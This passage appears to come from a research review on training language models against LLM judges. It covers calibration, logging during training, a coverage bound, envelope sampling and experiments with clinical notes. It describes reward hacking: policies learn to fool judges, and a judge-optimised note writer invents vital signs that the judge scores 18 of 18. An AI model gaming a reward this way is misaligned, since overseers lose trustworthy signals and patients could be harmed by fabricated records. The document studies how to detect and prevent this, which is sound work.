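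The change in accuracy is a more likely cause than reward hacking, because the share of wrong answers that the judge rated correct stayed at 9–10% throughout. Such a change can make any recalibration by score inaccurate. In the calibration set, 36% of the answers were correct. The policy did better than that in the main run, where the rewards were too low, and worse on the hard problems, where they were too high. On the hard problems, the drop from 36% to 17% would by itself mean that an answer scored at 0.50 had only a 27% chance of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but have not yet tried it.

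They did try the calibration they had fitted to mathematics on other subjects. The next table gives calibration errors on 1,024 answers per subject, before and after applying it.

| Subject | FuturixAI's judge, before → after | Comparison judge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
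| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The same 1,024 labels helped one judge in all four subjects and harmed the other in all four. Even FuturixAI's judge remained overconfident about programming. Only 74% of the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct passed their tests, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether code works without running it. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

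### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every condition that might matter.

| | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.7B |
| Size of judge | 0.6B to 8B | 27B |
| Judge's AUC on the policy's answers | 0.68–0.89 before training | 0.956 during training |
| KL penalty | None | Weight of 0.001 |
| Length of run | 150–250 steps of 64 answers | 100 steps of 256 answers |
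| Task | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
| Policy's held-out accuracy at the start | 33% and 61% | 72% |
| Answers used for calibration | 4,000 by the two policies before training | 1,024 by four other models |
| Runs per condition | 2 to 4 | 1 |

The strength of the judge is the best-supported explanation. Gao and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues and Wang all varied it, and weaker judges did worse each time. However, nobody has shown that the trend among Wang's judges continues up to 27 billion parameters. It is also unclear whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance to test this, and the judge with the bigger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but Wang had only 12 pairings, too few to settle the question.

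Accuracy on a fixed test is not a reliable measure of strength either. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge give ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts. Its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

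The KL penalty probably made little difference. A weight of 0.001 corresponds to an optimisation pressure β of 1,000, at which the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000 for every 0.01 difference in reward, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. Neither study varied the penalty, but it brought no benefit in the experiments of Gao and colleagues or in experiments with judges of up to 14 billion parameters.

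A shorter run is a more plausible explanation, but it is untested. Wang's false positive rates had typically risen 30% of the way to 1 between step 13 and step 49, depending on the pairing, so a hundred steps would have been enough to expose a weak judge. But the policies took longest to fool the Qwen 7B judge, and they might have needed even longer to fool a 27B judge.

Task difficulty matters in two ways. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points out that the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct is exactly

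(1 − accuracy)·(false positive rate) − accuracy·(share of correct answers rejected).

The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so a policy that is usually right has little room to inflate its score. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts while suppressing its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, so the gap came close to its maximum of about 0.8. When training instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed.

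Problem difficulty also affects which answers training reinforces. Lyu and colleagues planted types of flawed answer in a policy, then trained it on either hard problems, which it solved about 17% of the time, or easier ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge only when trained on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only when trained on the easier ones. When most answers to a problem are wrong, a flawed answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, however, because FuturixAI's judge showed no sign of being hacked during 50 training steps on hard problems.

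A difference in the algorithm may also have contributed. Wang's version of GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group. If all eight answers are wrong and their scores are nearly equal, the division turns tiny differences into a full-sized update. Agnihotri and Kapoor left this step out. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains any of the gap between the studies.

The comparison doesn't show whether the source of the calibration answers matters. The judges calibrated on the policies' own starting answers failed, and the one calibrated on other models' answers did well, but the judges were too different to attribute these results to the calibration answers. A two-parameter fit cannot change which of two answers scores higher, so the choice of answers may have made little difference in either study.

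### What to log during training

A developer cannot detect any of these failures from the reward curve, because it rises whether or not the policy is improving. To detect them, the developer needs reference labels for a small random sample of the current policy's outputs throughout the run.

The most useful comparison is between the share of outputs the judge accepts and the share that are actually good, on prompts the policy does not train on. If acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat, training is rewarding errors. Accuracy on the training samples is a poor substitute. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the false positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 1 before the ten-step stretch in which accuracy on the training samples was highest. With the Qwen 3B judge and the smaller policy, the rate reached that point at around step 17, while accuracy on the training samples kept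 rising until about step 40.

To track the false positive rate, the developer should fix the judge's threshold before training and apply it to each new batch of labelled outputs. The rate often changes early, but it can also rise while a well-calibrated judge is improving the policy, so the developer should check accuracy too. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which reflects both false positives and false negatives.

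The third quantity to log is the average reward minus the average reference label. It works for graded scores and needs no threshold. A small, steady negative value, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, is not alarming. A positive value is worth investigating, especially if it is growing. If the difference between reward and label has a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a gap of 0.11, as on the hard problems, takes about 100 labels, or ten steps at ten labels per step. That is barely fast enough for Wang's weakest judges. Averaging the reward separately over good and bad outputs also helps, because errors in the two groups then cannot cancel.

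Answer length is a poor warning sign that a policy is fooling the judge. In most of Wang's pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy wrote longer answers after training, but its answers grew just as much when the reward came from the answer key instead of the judge.

All of these measurements assume that the reference labels are correct. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, some policies earned high gold scores by writing outputs that deceived both the training judge and the gold judge. If a stronger model supplies the labels, people should check some of them, particularly when both judges' scores rise quickly.

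## Which model's outputs to label: the mathematical argument

To decide which notes the hospital should send to its physicians, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on how much a developer can lose by training on a recalibrated judge rather than on the reference score. They then look for the query distribution that makes this bound smallest. They treat one prompt at a time and assume that training reaches the ideal policy given by the exponential formula.

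### A bound on the loss

If physicians could score every note, the hospital would train on h directly and get the policy π_h. With a recalibrated judge it gets π_r. To compare the two, use the training objective with h as the reward:

J(μ) = (average of h over outputs of μ) − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π).

No policy has a higher J than π_h, so the loss from using the judge is J(π_h) − J(π_r). The theorem states that, for any query distribution ρ that can produce every output the base model can,

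J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The last factor is the recalibration error, the variance of h − r over outputs drawn from ρ. If the judge scores every output too high by the same amount, that constant affects neither the variance nor training.

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all outputs and trained policies, of the probability that a policy gives an output to the probability that ρ gives it. The trained policies are those that training would produce from the blended rewards r_t = (1 − t)·r + t·h, for t from 0 to 1, including π_r at t = 0 and π_h at t = 1. If one of these policies wrote a particular note a fifth of the time, and the physicians' sample contained it one time in a thousand, C would be at least 200.

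The proof has three steps.

1. The algebra that gives the ideal policy also shows that the loss equals (1/β)·KL(π_r‖π_h).
2. Let A(t) be the logarithm of the sum of π(x)·exp(βr_t(x)) over all outputs. Its second derivative is β² times the variance of h − r under the policy trained on r_t. The divergence in step 1 equals A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), so Taylor's theorem gives the loss exactly, as β times the integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − t)·Var_t(h − r), where Var_t is the variance under that policy.
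3. The labels reveal the variance under ρ, not under those policies. But no output is more than C times as likely under any of them as under ρ, so their variances are at most C times the variance under ρ. The integral of (1 − t) is 1/2, which gives the bound.

All the slack comes from the third step. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, had already proved a result similar to the second, in which the loss is at most β times the average squared error under one of the in-between policies.

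ρ affects the loss only through the recalibrated judge. The choice of outputs to label determines which errors the labels reveal, and therefore how the judge is recalibrated.

Base-model samples tend to have a large coverage factor because training favours outputs that the base model seldom writes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a judge that misranks some outputs, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training then changes the probability of an output with judge score u by a factor proportional to exp(βu). At β = 100, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top 1% of the judge's ranking, compared with 1% of base-model samples.

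### Four rare errors

Suppose a prompt has five possible outputs. One is good, with a true score of 0 and a probability of 99% under the base model. The other four are bad, each with a true score of −1 and a probability of 0.25%. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad one 6, which is 7 too high. Labelling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

At β = 2, training on the uncorrected judge multiplies the odds of each bad output relative to the good one by e¹², or about 163,000.

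| Bad outputs labelled | Share of the trained policy on bad outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 3.3 |
| Three of the four | 99.8% | 4.0 |
| All four | 0.1% | 0 |

Labelling three of the four hardly changes the share of bad outputs, because the policy shifts probability from those three to the fourth. The loss rises, because a policy must move further from the base model to concentrate on one rare output than on four.

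The hospital therefore has to find all four. Each appears once in 400 base-model samples. On average, the first takes 100 draws to find, the second another 133, the third another 200 and the last another 400, about 830 in total. Sampling from a distribution that gave all five outputs the same probability would take about 10.

The bound only slightly reflects this difference. Before any repair, the coverage factor C is about 100 for base-model samples and 5 for the even distribution. But the even distribution samples the judge's errors far more often, so its error variance is 7.8 instead of 0.49. The bound is 48 for base-model samples and 39 for the even distribution, while the true loss is 3.3 in both cases. A low coverage factor helps only once the labels have made the measured error small. At β = 2, an error variance of 0.01 guarantees a loss below 0.05 if C is 5, but only below 1 if C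 is 100.

### When the base model is the better source

Now suppose the judge gives the four bad outputs their correct score of −1, but gives the good output −7 instead of 0. The differences between scores are the same as before, so training on the uncorrected judge again puts 99.9% of the policy's probability on bad outputs.

This time the base model is the best source of labels. Its first sample is almost certainly the good output, and labelling that one sample corrects the judge completely. The judge-optimised model produces the good output only about once in 1,650 samples, and the judge scores all its other outputs correctly, so a hospital that labelled this model's samples would probably conclude that nothing was wrong with the judge.

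Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate this opposite case with a diagram but have not tested it on a language model. In both their language-model experiments, the judge overrates outputs that are rare under the base model.

The next table gives the expected number of draws needed to find every misjudged output. The last column uses scores from their simulations, in which the judge gives the four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 instead of 6 each.

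| Source of the outputs | Four rare outputs overrated equally | Usual output underrated | Four rare outputs overrated unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 833 | 1 | 833 |
| Judge-optimised model | 8 | 1,645 | about 445,000 |
| Half from each | 17 | 2 | about 1,260 |
| Even over all five outputs | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The judges in the first two columns differ only by a constant. If the hospital used a few base-model labels to shift the second judge's scores until their average matched the physicians', the second problem would become nearly the same as the first. So, at least when each label corrects only one output, which source is better can depend on the judge's arbitrary zero point.

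In the last column, 99.7% of the judge-optimised model's outputs are the most overrated one. Correcting the judge's score for that output alone and retraining would still leave 98% of the new policy's outputs bad. The least overrated output matters much less, because if the scores for the other three were corrected, only 4.9% of the new policy's outputs would be bad.

Drawing half the sample from each model is a simple precaution that works well in the first two columns but fails in the third. Envelope sampling, described below, is meant to handle that case.

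### How the number of labels grows

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general version of the rare-error example. There is one good output, and K bad ones share a probability ε under the base model. The judge overrates all the bad outputs equally, and each label still corrects only one output. The optimisation pressure must be high enough for the uncorrected judge to make the bad outputs at least as likely as the good one, and a second, more technical condition also requires β to be large enough. For a chosen failure probability δ:

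- With up to (K/2ε)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))) base-model labels, at least 4·log(1/δ) bad outputs remain unlabelled, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) labels from the envelope, the developer finds every bad output, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With (K/2)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))) labels or fewer, every query distribution fails in the same way as the base model.

With K = 100 bad outputs that share ε = 1% of the probability, and δ = 5%, base-model sampling fails with up to about 7,100 labels and the envelope succeeds with about 1,540. No source can succeed with 71 or fewer. The constants are loose, since the expected number of base-model draws needed is about 52,000. The theorem establishes that the envelope needs on the order of K·log K labels, which is the best possible growth rate, and that the base model needs about 1/ε times as many.

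The model makes the envelope look better than it would be in practice, partly because its single good output stands in for a whole set of equally good ones. Nobody knows whether a rare output is harmful until it has been labelled, so a sampler that spreads its draws evenly will also draw the harmless ones. With 13 good outputs instead of one, it would need about 35 draws to find the four bad ones, not 10. A language model could write an astronomically large number of notes, so an even spread would almost never include the ones that matter.

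The rule that a label corrects only one output also exaggerates the difference. A physician will hardly ever see the same note twice, so any useful correction has to generalise. Suppose one labelled note with invented vital signs corrects the judge on all such notes. If 1% of the base model's notes have this error, labelling 299 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one example. The judge-optimised model would produce an example almost at once, so the ratio of labels needed from the two models is still about 1/ε, but the hospital may be able to collect a few hundred labels. If only one note in a thousand had the error, it would need about 3,000.

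### The envelope

The coverage factor depends on h, which the hospital does not know before it buys labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set F of plausible rewards and guard against the worst of them.

For each output x, let π̄(x) be the highest probability that training on any reward in F could give it. The worst-case coverage factor of a query distribution ρ is then the largest value of π̄(x)/ρ(x). The distribution that minimises it makes this ratio the same for every output:

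ρ*(x) = π̄(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of π̄(y) over all outputs y.

For any ρ with a finite coverage factor, the average of π̄(x)/ρ(x) over draws from ρ is Z. The largest ratio cannot be below the average, so no ρ can have a coverage factor below Z, and ρ* has a factor of exactly Z.

For example, suppose there are two outputs and two plausible rewards. Training on one reward would give the outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training on the other would reverse them. Both outputs have π̄ = 0.9, so sampling from the envelope draws each half the time and gives a worst-case factor of 1.8. Sampling from either trained policy alone would give a worst-case factor of 9.

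Dandapanthula and colleagues credit this result to Yuri Shtarkov's 1987 work on data compression. Xie, Foster and colleagues proved the same fact about exploration in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They showed that the best achievable worst-case coverage equals the sum, over every pair of situation and action, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair.

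The new part is the choice of F. It contains every reward of the form j + u, where u is a correction to the judge. The standard deviation of u over outputs of the judge-optimised model must be at most M, and the values of u on any two outputs must differ by at most S.

The formula for the envelope follows from asking how likely a correction within these limits could make one output. The best way to promote x is to raise its score alone, by as much as the limits allow. If the judge-optimised model gives x a probability of s, the largest permitted rise is

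σ(s) = the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

Raising a score by σ multiplies the output's odds by exp(βσ), so

π̄(x) = π_j(x)·w(π_j(x)), with w(s) = 1/[s + (1 − s)·exp(−β·σ(s))].

The weight w falls as s rises, because a correction can make a rare output many times more likely but can at most double the probability of an output that appears half the time. If βσ = 4, for instance, the weight is 2.0 for an output with probability 0.5, 8.6 at 0.1 and 52 at 0.001. The envelope is therefore the judge-optimised model with extra weight on its rare outputs. It keeps the overrated outputs that training has made common and includes more of the underrated ones that training has made rare.

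In the five-output example, with S = 7 and M = 3.5, the envelope is almost exactly even across the outputs, so the last row of the table on expected draws also applies to envelope sampling.

### Whether the truth lies near the judge

The guarantee holds only if F contains both the reference score and the recalibrated judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify this.

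In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue against a similar assumption, that a proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than a constant. They found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They assume instead that the two rewards are correlated over the base policy's behaviour. A developer can check this by labelling the base model's outputs, but the correlation breaks down once training starts to exploit the proxy.

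*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a stronger penalty for drifting rather than a different choice of labels. The penalty's weight is the standard deviation of the proxy's scores multiplied by √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation. The second factor is 0.44 at c = 0.9 and still 0.14 at c = 0.99.

A high correlation between a proxy and the true goal may not make the proxy safe to optimise if large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its errors. For heavy-tailed errors, it suggests that a correlation of 0.9 does not justify selecting more strictly than the top 49% of candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

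The hospital can be sure that the truth lies in F in one situation, when the judge and the physicians both score notes from 0 to 1. Their disagreement then always lies between −1 and 1, so S = 2 and M = 1 are certain to be large enough. But with these values the guarantee is almost useless. At β = 10, with outputs as long as clinical notes, Z is close to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The hospital would need an error variance of about 4 in 100 billion to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

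Minimising the coverage factor may also not minimise the loss, because the variance in the bound depends on ρ too, and ρ* does not take that into account. To avoid this problem, Dandapanthula and colleagues replace the variance with its largest possible value, S². The envelope minimises the resulting bound, (β/2)·S²·C(ρ), where C(ρ) is the worst-case factor. However, this bound holds even if the labels have not improved the judge at all. In the five-output example it is about 245, while the actual loss from the uncorrected judge is 3.3. The proof makes the envelope a sensible candidate, but the case for using it rests more on the label-count theorem and on experiments.

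### Drawing samples from the envelope

Dandapanthula and colleagues give two ways to sample from the envelope. The first is rejection sampling:

1. Train the judge-optimised model, π_j.
2. Draw an output x from π_j and compute its probability s by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Keep x with probability w(s)·exp(−βS). Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The method keeps a fraction Z·exp(−βS) of the draws. In the five-output example, exp(βS) is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and Z is about 5, so the sampler needs roughly 240,000 proposals for each output it keeps. With the four unequal errors and S = 9, it needs 13 million. Generating proposals takes computing time rather than physicians' time, but it is impractical to generate 240,000 clinical notes to obtain one.

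The sampler needs this many proposals partly because it uses exp(βS) as the ceiling on the weights. The largest weight in the five-output example is about 1,640, and using that as the ceiling would reduce the number of proposals to about 330. With a language model, though, nobody can list all the outputs to find the largest weight.

The formulas also imply a limit on how much rejection sampling can lower the worst-case coverage factor. This factor is Z for the envelope and at most exp(βS) for the judge-optimised model, and the acceptance rate is Z/exp(βS). A sampler that keeps 80% of its proposals can therefore lower the factor by at most 20%. To lower it tenfold, the sampler would have to discard at least 90% of its proposals.

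The second method avoids rejection by adding a bonus to the judge's score,

b(x) = (1/β)·log w(π_j(x)),

which lies between 0 and S. Training the base model on j + b gives the envelope exactly, because the exponential of β times the bonus is the weight w.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this second method on problems with 32, 128 or 512 possible outputs, where they could compute the right answer. Natural-gradient updates, which take account of how each step changes the policy's probabilities, recovered the envelope in all 1,458 runs. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, did less well with updates estimated from batches of 256 samples, succeeding in all 486 runs at β = 0.5 but in only 81 of 486 at β = 6. On the same problems, rejection sampling with a cap of 200,000 proposals produced the desired 512 samples in 252 of 486 settings and no samples in 167. They have not yet shown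 that the bonus method works for a language model, which has too many possible outputs to enumerate.

Both methods treat π_j as the ideal policy for the uncorrected judge, but a real preliminary run may never sample a certain kind of bad note, and the envelope built from it will then miss that kind too. Still, the preliminary run doesn't have to be very strong to be useful. In the example with four equal errors, a model trained at β = 0.5 instead of 2 would produce bad outputs 17% of the time, and the hospital would find all four errors in about 49 draws instead of 833.

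### Setting β, M and S

The planned training run already fixes β.

Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend setting M to roughly the root-mean-square difference between h and j on the judge-optimised model's outputs. Measuring this difference requires reference labels, so the hospital would have to label some of that model's notes before it could decide how to sample from the envelope. In their simulations, the researchers set M and S using the true scores, which a developer would not have.

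In practice, M hardly matters for long texts, because it affects the weights only for outputs whose probability is above about (M/S)², and any single clinical note is far less likely than that.

The researchers choose S by drawing a small pilot batch from π_j and adjusting S until the sampler accepts a target share of the proposals, which was 80% in their main experiment with clinical notes. This makes sampling practical, but S no longer represents how far the judge might be from the truth. A note of 300 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.7, has a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁷. At β = 10, the sampler would accept 80% of such notes only if S were about 10.6, even though two sets of scores between 0 and 1 can never require an S above 2. In that experiment, the researchers let S range from 2 to 256.

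With S at its true value of 2, the sampler would accept practically every note, so the envelope would be practically the same as the judge-optimised model. With the larger values, the envelope is the judge-optimised model without some of its most predictable notes. Since every extra token lowers a note's probability, the rule will also tend to keep longer notes, whether or not the judge's errors are related to length.

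Setting S too low does limited damage if the judge overrates rare outputs. In the five-output example, with S = 1 and M at least 0.5, drawing from the envelope turns up the four bad outputs about as quickly as drawing from the judge-optimised model. The damage is greater if the judge underrates a good output, because reaching that output with S = 1 would take about 640 draws instead of 5.

### Labelling in two rounds

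Zhao and colleagues reach a different answer, and they do so without assuming that an existing judge is close to the truth. They split the labels between two sources:

1. Label m outputs from the base model, fit a reward model to them, and train the base model against it to get an interim policy.
2. Label n outputs from the interim policy, refit the reward model on all m + n labels, and train the base model again from the start.

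To bring the loss below a target L, the second round needs on the order of β/L labels. The first round needs on the order of β²D² labels, where D² measures how well base-model samples constrain the reward model. D² is the largest squared difference that two candidate rewards can have on any one output, divided by their average squared difference on base-model samples.

The advantage of this procedure is that poor coverage only adds a term to the number of labels required, whereas in an alternative guarantee that Zhao and colleagues derive, the coverage factor multiplies the whole label count. With β = 2, a target loss of 0.01, and D² and the coverage factor both equal to 400, the first guarantee requires about 1,800 labels and the second about 80,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

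The saving depends on the reward model. Zhao and colleagues assume that their model can represent the true reward. If rewards depend on a modest number of features, D² can be about as small as that number, and labelling a few hundred ordinary outputs might be enough to teach the reward model how to score rare ones. If nothing learned from one output carries over to another, as in the five-output example, D² is 400 and the first round is again a search for rare outputs.

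The first round is meant to bring every estimated score within 1/β of the truth. After that, none of the policies that matter for the bound gives any output more than e⁴, or about 55, times the probability that the interim policy gives it, so the remaining samples can all come from the interim policy. An existing judge could replace the first round if its scores were already that accurate on every output, apart from a constant added to all of them. At β = 2, its errors could be no larger than 0.5, but the judge in the five-output example is off by 7.

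## Experiments that compare the sources of labels

The best source of labels depends on which outputs the judge gets wrong and how widely each label corrects it, and a developer knows neither in advance. The most direct evidence comes from three sets of experiments that Dandapanthula and colleagues published alongside their theory in October 2026. In each, they corrected the same judge with labels from the base model, the judge-optimised model and the envelope, and compared the resulting policies.

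### Eight labelled clinical notes

In the clinical experiment, Qwen3 4B drafts notes from the doctor–patient conversations in ACI-Bench, a public collection. The judge, Qwen3 8B, uses a completeness rubric that gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stands in for the physicians. It rates each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counts the numerical vital signs that the transcript does not support. A note with three or more unsupported vital signs counts as a severe fabrication.

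In one consultation, the doctor said the patient's vital signs looked completely normal but gave no numbers. The judge-optimised model's note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings. The judge gave this note 18 points out of 18. The reference model rated it 0.5 and counted six invented values.

The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a copy of the writer against the uncorrected judge for 64 updates. This gives the judge-optimised model.
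2. Choose eight consultations and label one note for each, drawn from the base model, the judge-optimised model or the envelope.
3. Have a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the judge's rubric after reading the transcripts, the notes and both sets of scores. Every change must respond to a disagreement between the judge and the reference on these notes, although the editor may generalise from it.
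4. Score a fixed pool of 256 base-model notes with the new rubric. For each of 16 consultations, pair the best note with the worst and the second best with the second worst.
5. Train the writer on these 32 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better note in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The judge never scores anything the model writes during this training. Its errors matter only through the way it ranks the 256 base-model notes.

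The researchers ran the procedure with three seeds, each with its own labelled notes, rubric and training run. They tested every trained model on 64 notes from 16 other consultations. The table gives the results after 64 updates.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications, of 192 notes | Reference quality | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29 | 0.589 | 6.72 |
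| Judge-optimised model | 1 | 0.680 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 4.62 |

Labels from the judge-optimised model and from the envelope both gave better results than base-model labels in every seed. The judge-optimised model is the simpler of those two sources, and its labels led to about one fewer unsupported claim per note than the envelope labels did (95% interval 0.28 to 2.03). The difference in quality between the two was within the noise.

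The two sources could not differ much because their notes largely overlapped. The researchers set the envelope sampler to accept about 80% of the judge-optimised model's notes, and 17 of the 24 notes it selected were also in the judge-optimised arm.

Base-model labels did worse partly because a sample of eight notes rarely contains a severe case. The untrained model's rate of severe fabrication was 1.6%, so the chance that eight of its notes include at least one is 1 − 0.984⁸, or about 12%. In the first seed, a model trained on the uncorrected judge made severe fabrications in 15 of 64 notes, and at that rate the chance is 88%. The 1.6% is rough because it comes from one note in 64, but even at 4.7%, the top of its confidence interval, eight base-model notes would have only about a one in three chance of including a severe case.

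Dandapanthula and colleagues continued training to 128 updates with the base-model and envelope labels, but not with the judge-optimised ones.

| Updates | Severe fabrications, base-model labels | Severe fabrications, envelope labels | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
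| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The source of the labels made no difference at 32 updates. By 128 updates, the gap in quality was 0.095 (interval 0.049 to 0.150). Much of the gap in fabrication comes from one seed, which had 26 of the 38 severe cases in the base-model arm. In the other two seeds, the rate of severe cases was 9.4%, still well above the untrained model's.

Envelope labels prevented harm, but they did not make training clearly worthwhile. With them, the final quality was 0.658, practically the same as the untrained model's 0.651. Even the 0.680 from judge-optimised labels is within the untrained model's confidence interval (0.608 to 0.693). On this evidence, a hospital that bought eight well-chosen labels and trained its model would get notes about as good as the ones it already had.

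### What the two rubrics reward

The editor wrote rubrics that penalised invented vital signs whether it used base-model or envelope labels. In all three seeds, the rubrics written from base-model labels capped or reduced the score of a note that contained them, while those written from envelope labels gave it the minimum score. Dandapanthula and colleagues published both rubrics from the first seed, and the difference in wording changes which notes score highest.

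If a transcript never mentions vital signs, an honest note scores 0 for that element under the rubric from base-model labels because it has nothing to record. An unsupported claim caps the score at 1, although "pervasive invention" may reduce it to 0, so a note with made-up readings can score one point higher than an honest one. If the doctor says only that the vital signs are normal, the honest note earns partial credit of 1 point, and a note with invented numbers may get the same score.

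Under the rubric from envelope labels, any invented set of numbers scores 0 and a note loses no points for omitting what the transcript never provided, so inventing readings can no longer gain a point.

One point out of 18 is 0.056 on the judge's scale. The training procedure treated any gap above 0.01 as a clear preference, so a one-point difference could determine which note in a pair became more likely.

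With the base-model labels, the editor thus addressed the right problem but set too weak a penalty, perhaps because the eight notes contained only milder cases. Someone who read the rubric with this loophole in mind might have closed it without more labels. The experiment does not separate the value of the labels from the quality of the editing, because every arm used the same editor with one call per seed.

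### How stable the clinical result is

In the first seed, the researchers also trained the model without correcting the judge. Severe fabrications appeared in 15 of 64 notes, compared with 13 when the judge was corrected with eight base-model labels and none when it was corrected with envelope labels.

A second control is less favourable to the envelope. The researchers kept the first seed's two rubrics and repeated only the training, twice. The envelope rubric, which had produced no severe fabrications in its first 64 notes, produced 10 in 128, compared with 15 in 128 for the base-model rubric. Quality was still higher with the envelope rubric in both repeats, but in one of them the difference was only 0.011, which is within the noise.

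Across all five training runs at 64 updates, severe fabrications appeared in 14 of 320 notes with envelope labels and 44 of 320 with base-model labels. This difference is about threefold, in the same direction as the sevenfold difference in the main results but smaller.

The researchers also tried a stronger version of the envelope, which accepted only half of the judge-optimised model's notes. It gave 11 severe fabrications in 192 notes and a quality of 0.630. Labelling the model's notes without a filter is the same as accepting all of them, so the three settings form a sequence.

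| Share of judge-optimised notes accepted (target) | Severe fabrications, of 192 | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reweighting) | 1 | 0.680 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.666 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.630 |

The results got worse as the sampler reweighted the notes more. The differences in quality between neighbouring rows are within the noise, so this is weak evidence that reweighting does harm and stronger evidence that it brought no large benefit on this task.

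An earlier version of the experiment used different models throughout. Qwen2.5 14B wrote the notes, Qwen2.5 72B judged them, and Claude Opus 4.8 was both the reference and the editor. The researchers ran this version with one seed and no judge-optimised arm, and scored 1,600 notes per condition.

| Condition | Reference score, out of 18 | Notes with any substantive fabrication | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
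|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.36 | 71.9% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the uncorrected judge | 10.25 | 90.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained after base-model labels | 10.70 | 90.3% | 17.4% |
| Trained after envelope labels | 12.62 | 65.3% | 0.2% |

The pattern matches the one in the newer experiment, so a quirk of one model family is unlikely to explain it. But the experiment had no judge-optimised arm, so its results cannot show whether the envelope's reweighting contributed anything.

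The results also suggest that rarity is only part of the explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the base model's notes contained some substantive fabrication, so a sample of eight would usually have included five or six such notes. Yet the editor added only one new penalty in response to the base-model sample, on the treatment plan, and training raised the overall rate of fabrication to 90%. With the envelope sample, the editor added penalties for fabrication to four elements of the rubric.

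The editor's instructions may explain some of this. The editor received each note with only the two overall scores, and its instructions were to fix the disagreements it saw and leave the rest of the rubric alone. A disagreement is much easier to notice when the judge scores a note very highly and the reference scores it poorly, and training against the judge produces more notes like that.

### Trivia with a judge that rewards agreement

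In the two-answer trivia task, the user suggests a wrong answer. This task removes the editor and the training run, leaving only the choice of outputs. Qwen3.8 27B answers the questions with a factual hint and also serves as the judge that rewards agreement.

Labelling an answer replaces the judge's score for it with the true score wherever the answer appears. Dandapanthula and colleagues then apply the exponential formula at β = 4. With no labels, this raises the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The table covers 58 questions, so there are 116 possible labels.

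| | Base model | Judge-optimised model | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of draws that are wrong answers | 3% | 38% | 50% |
| Error after 256 draws | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
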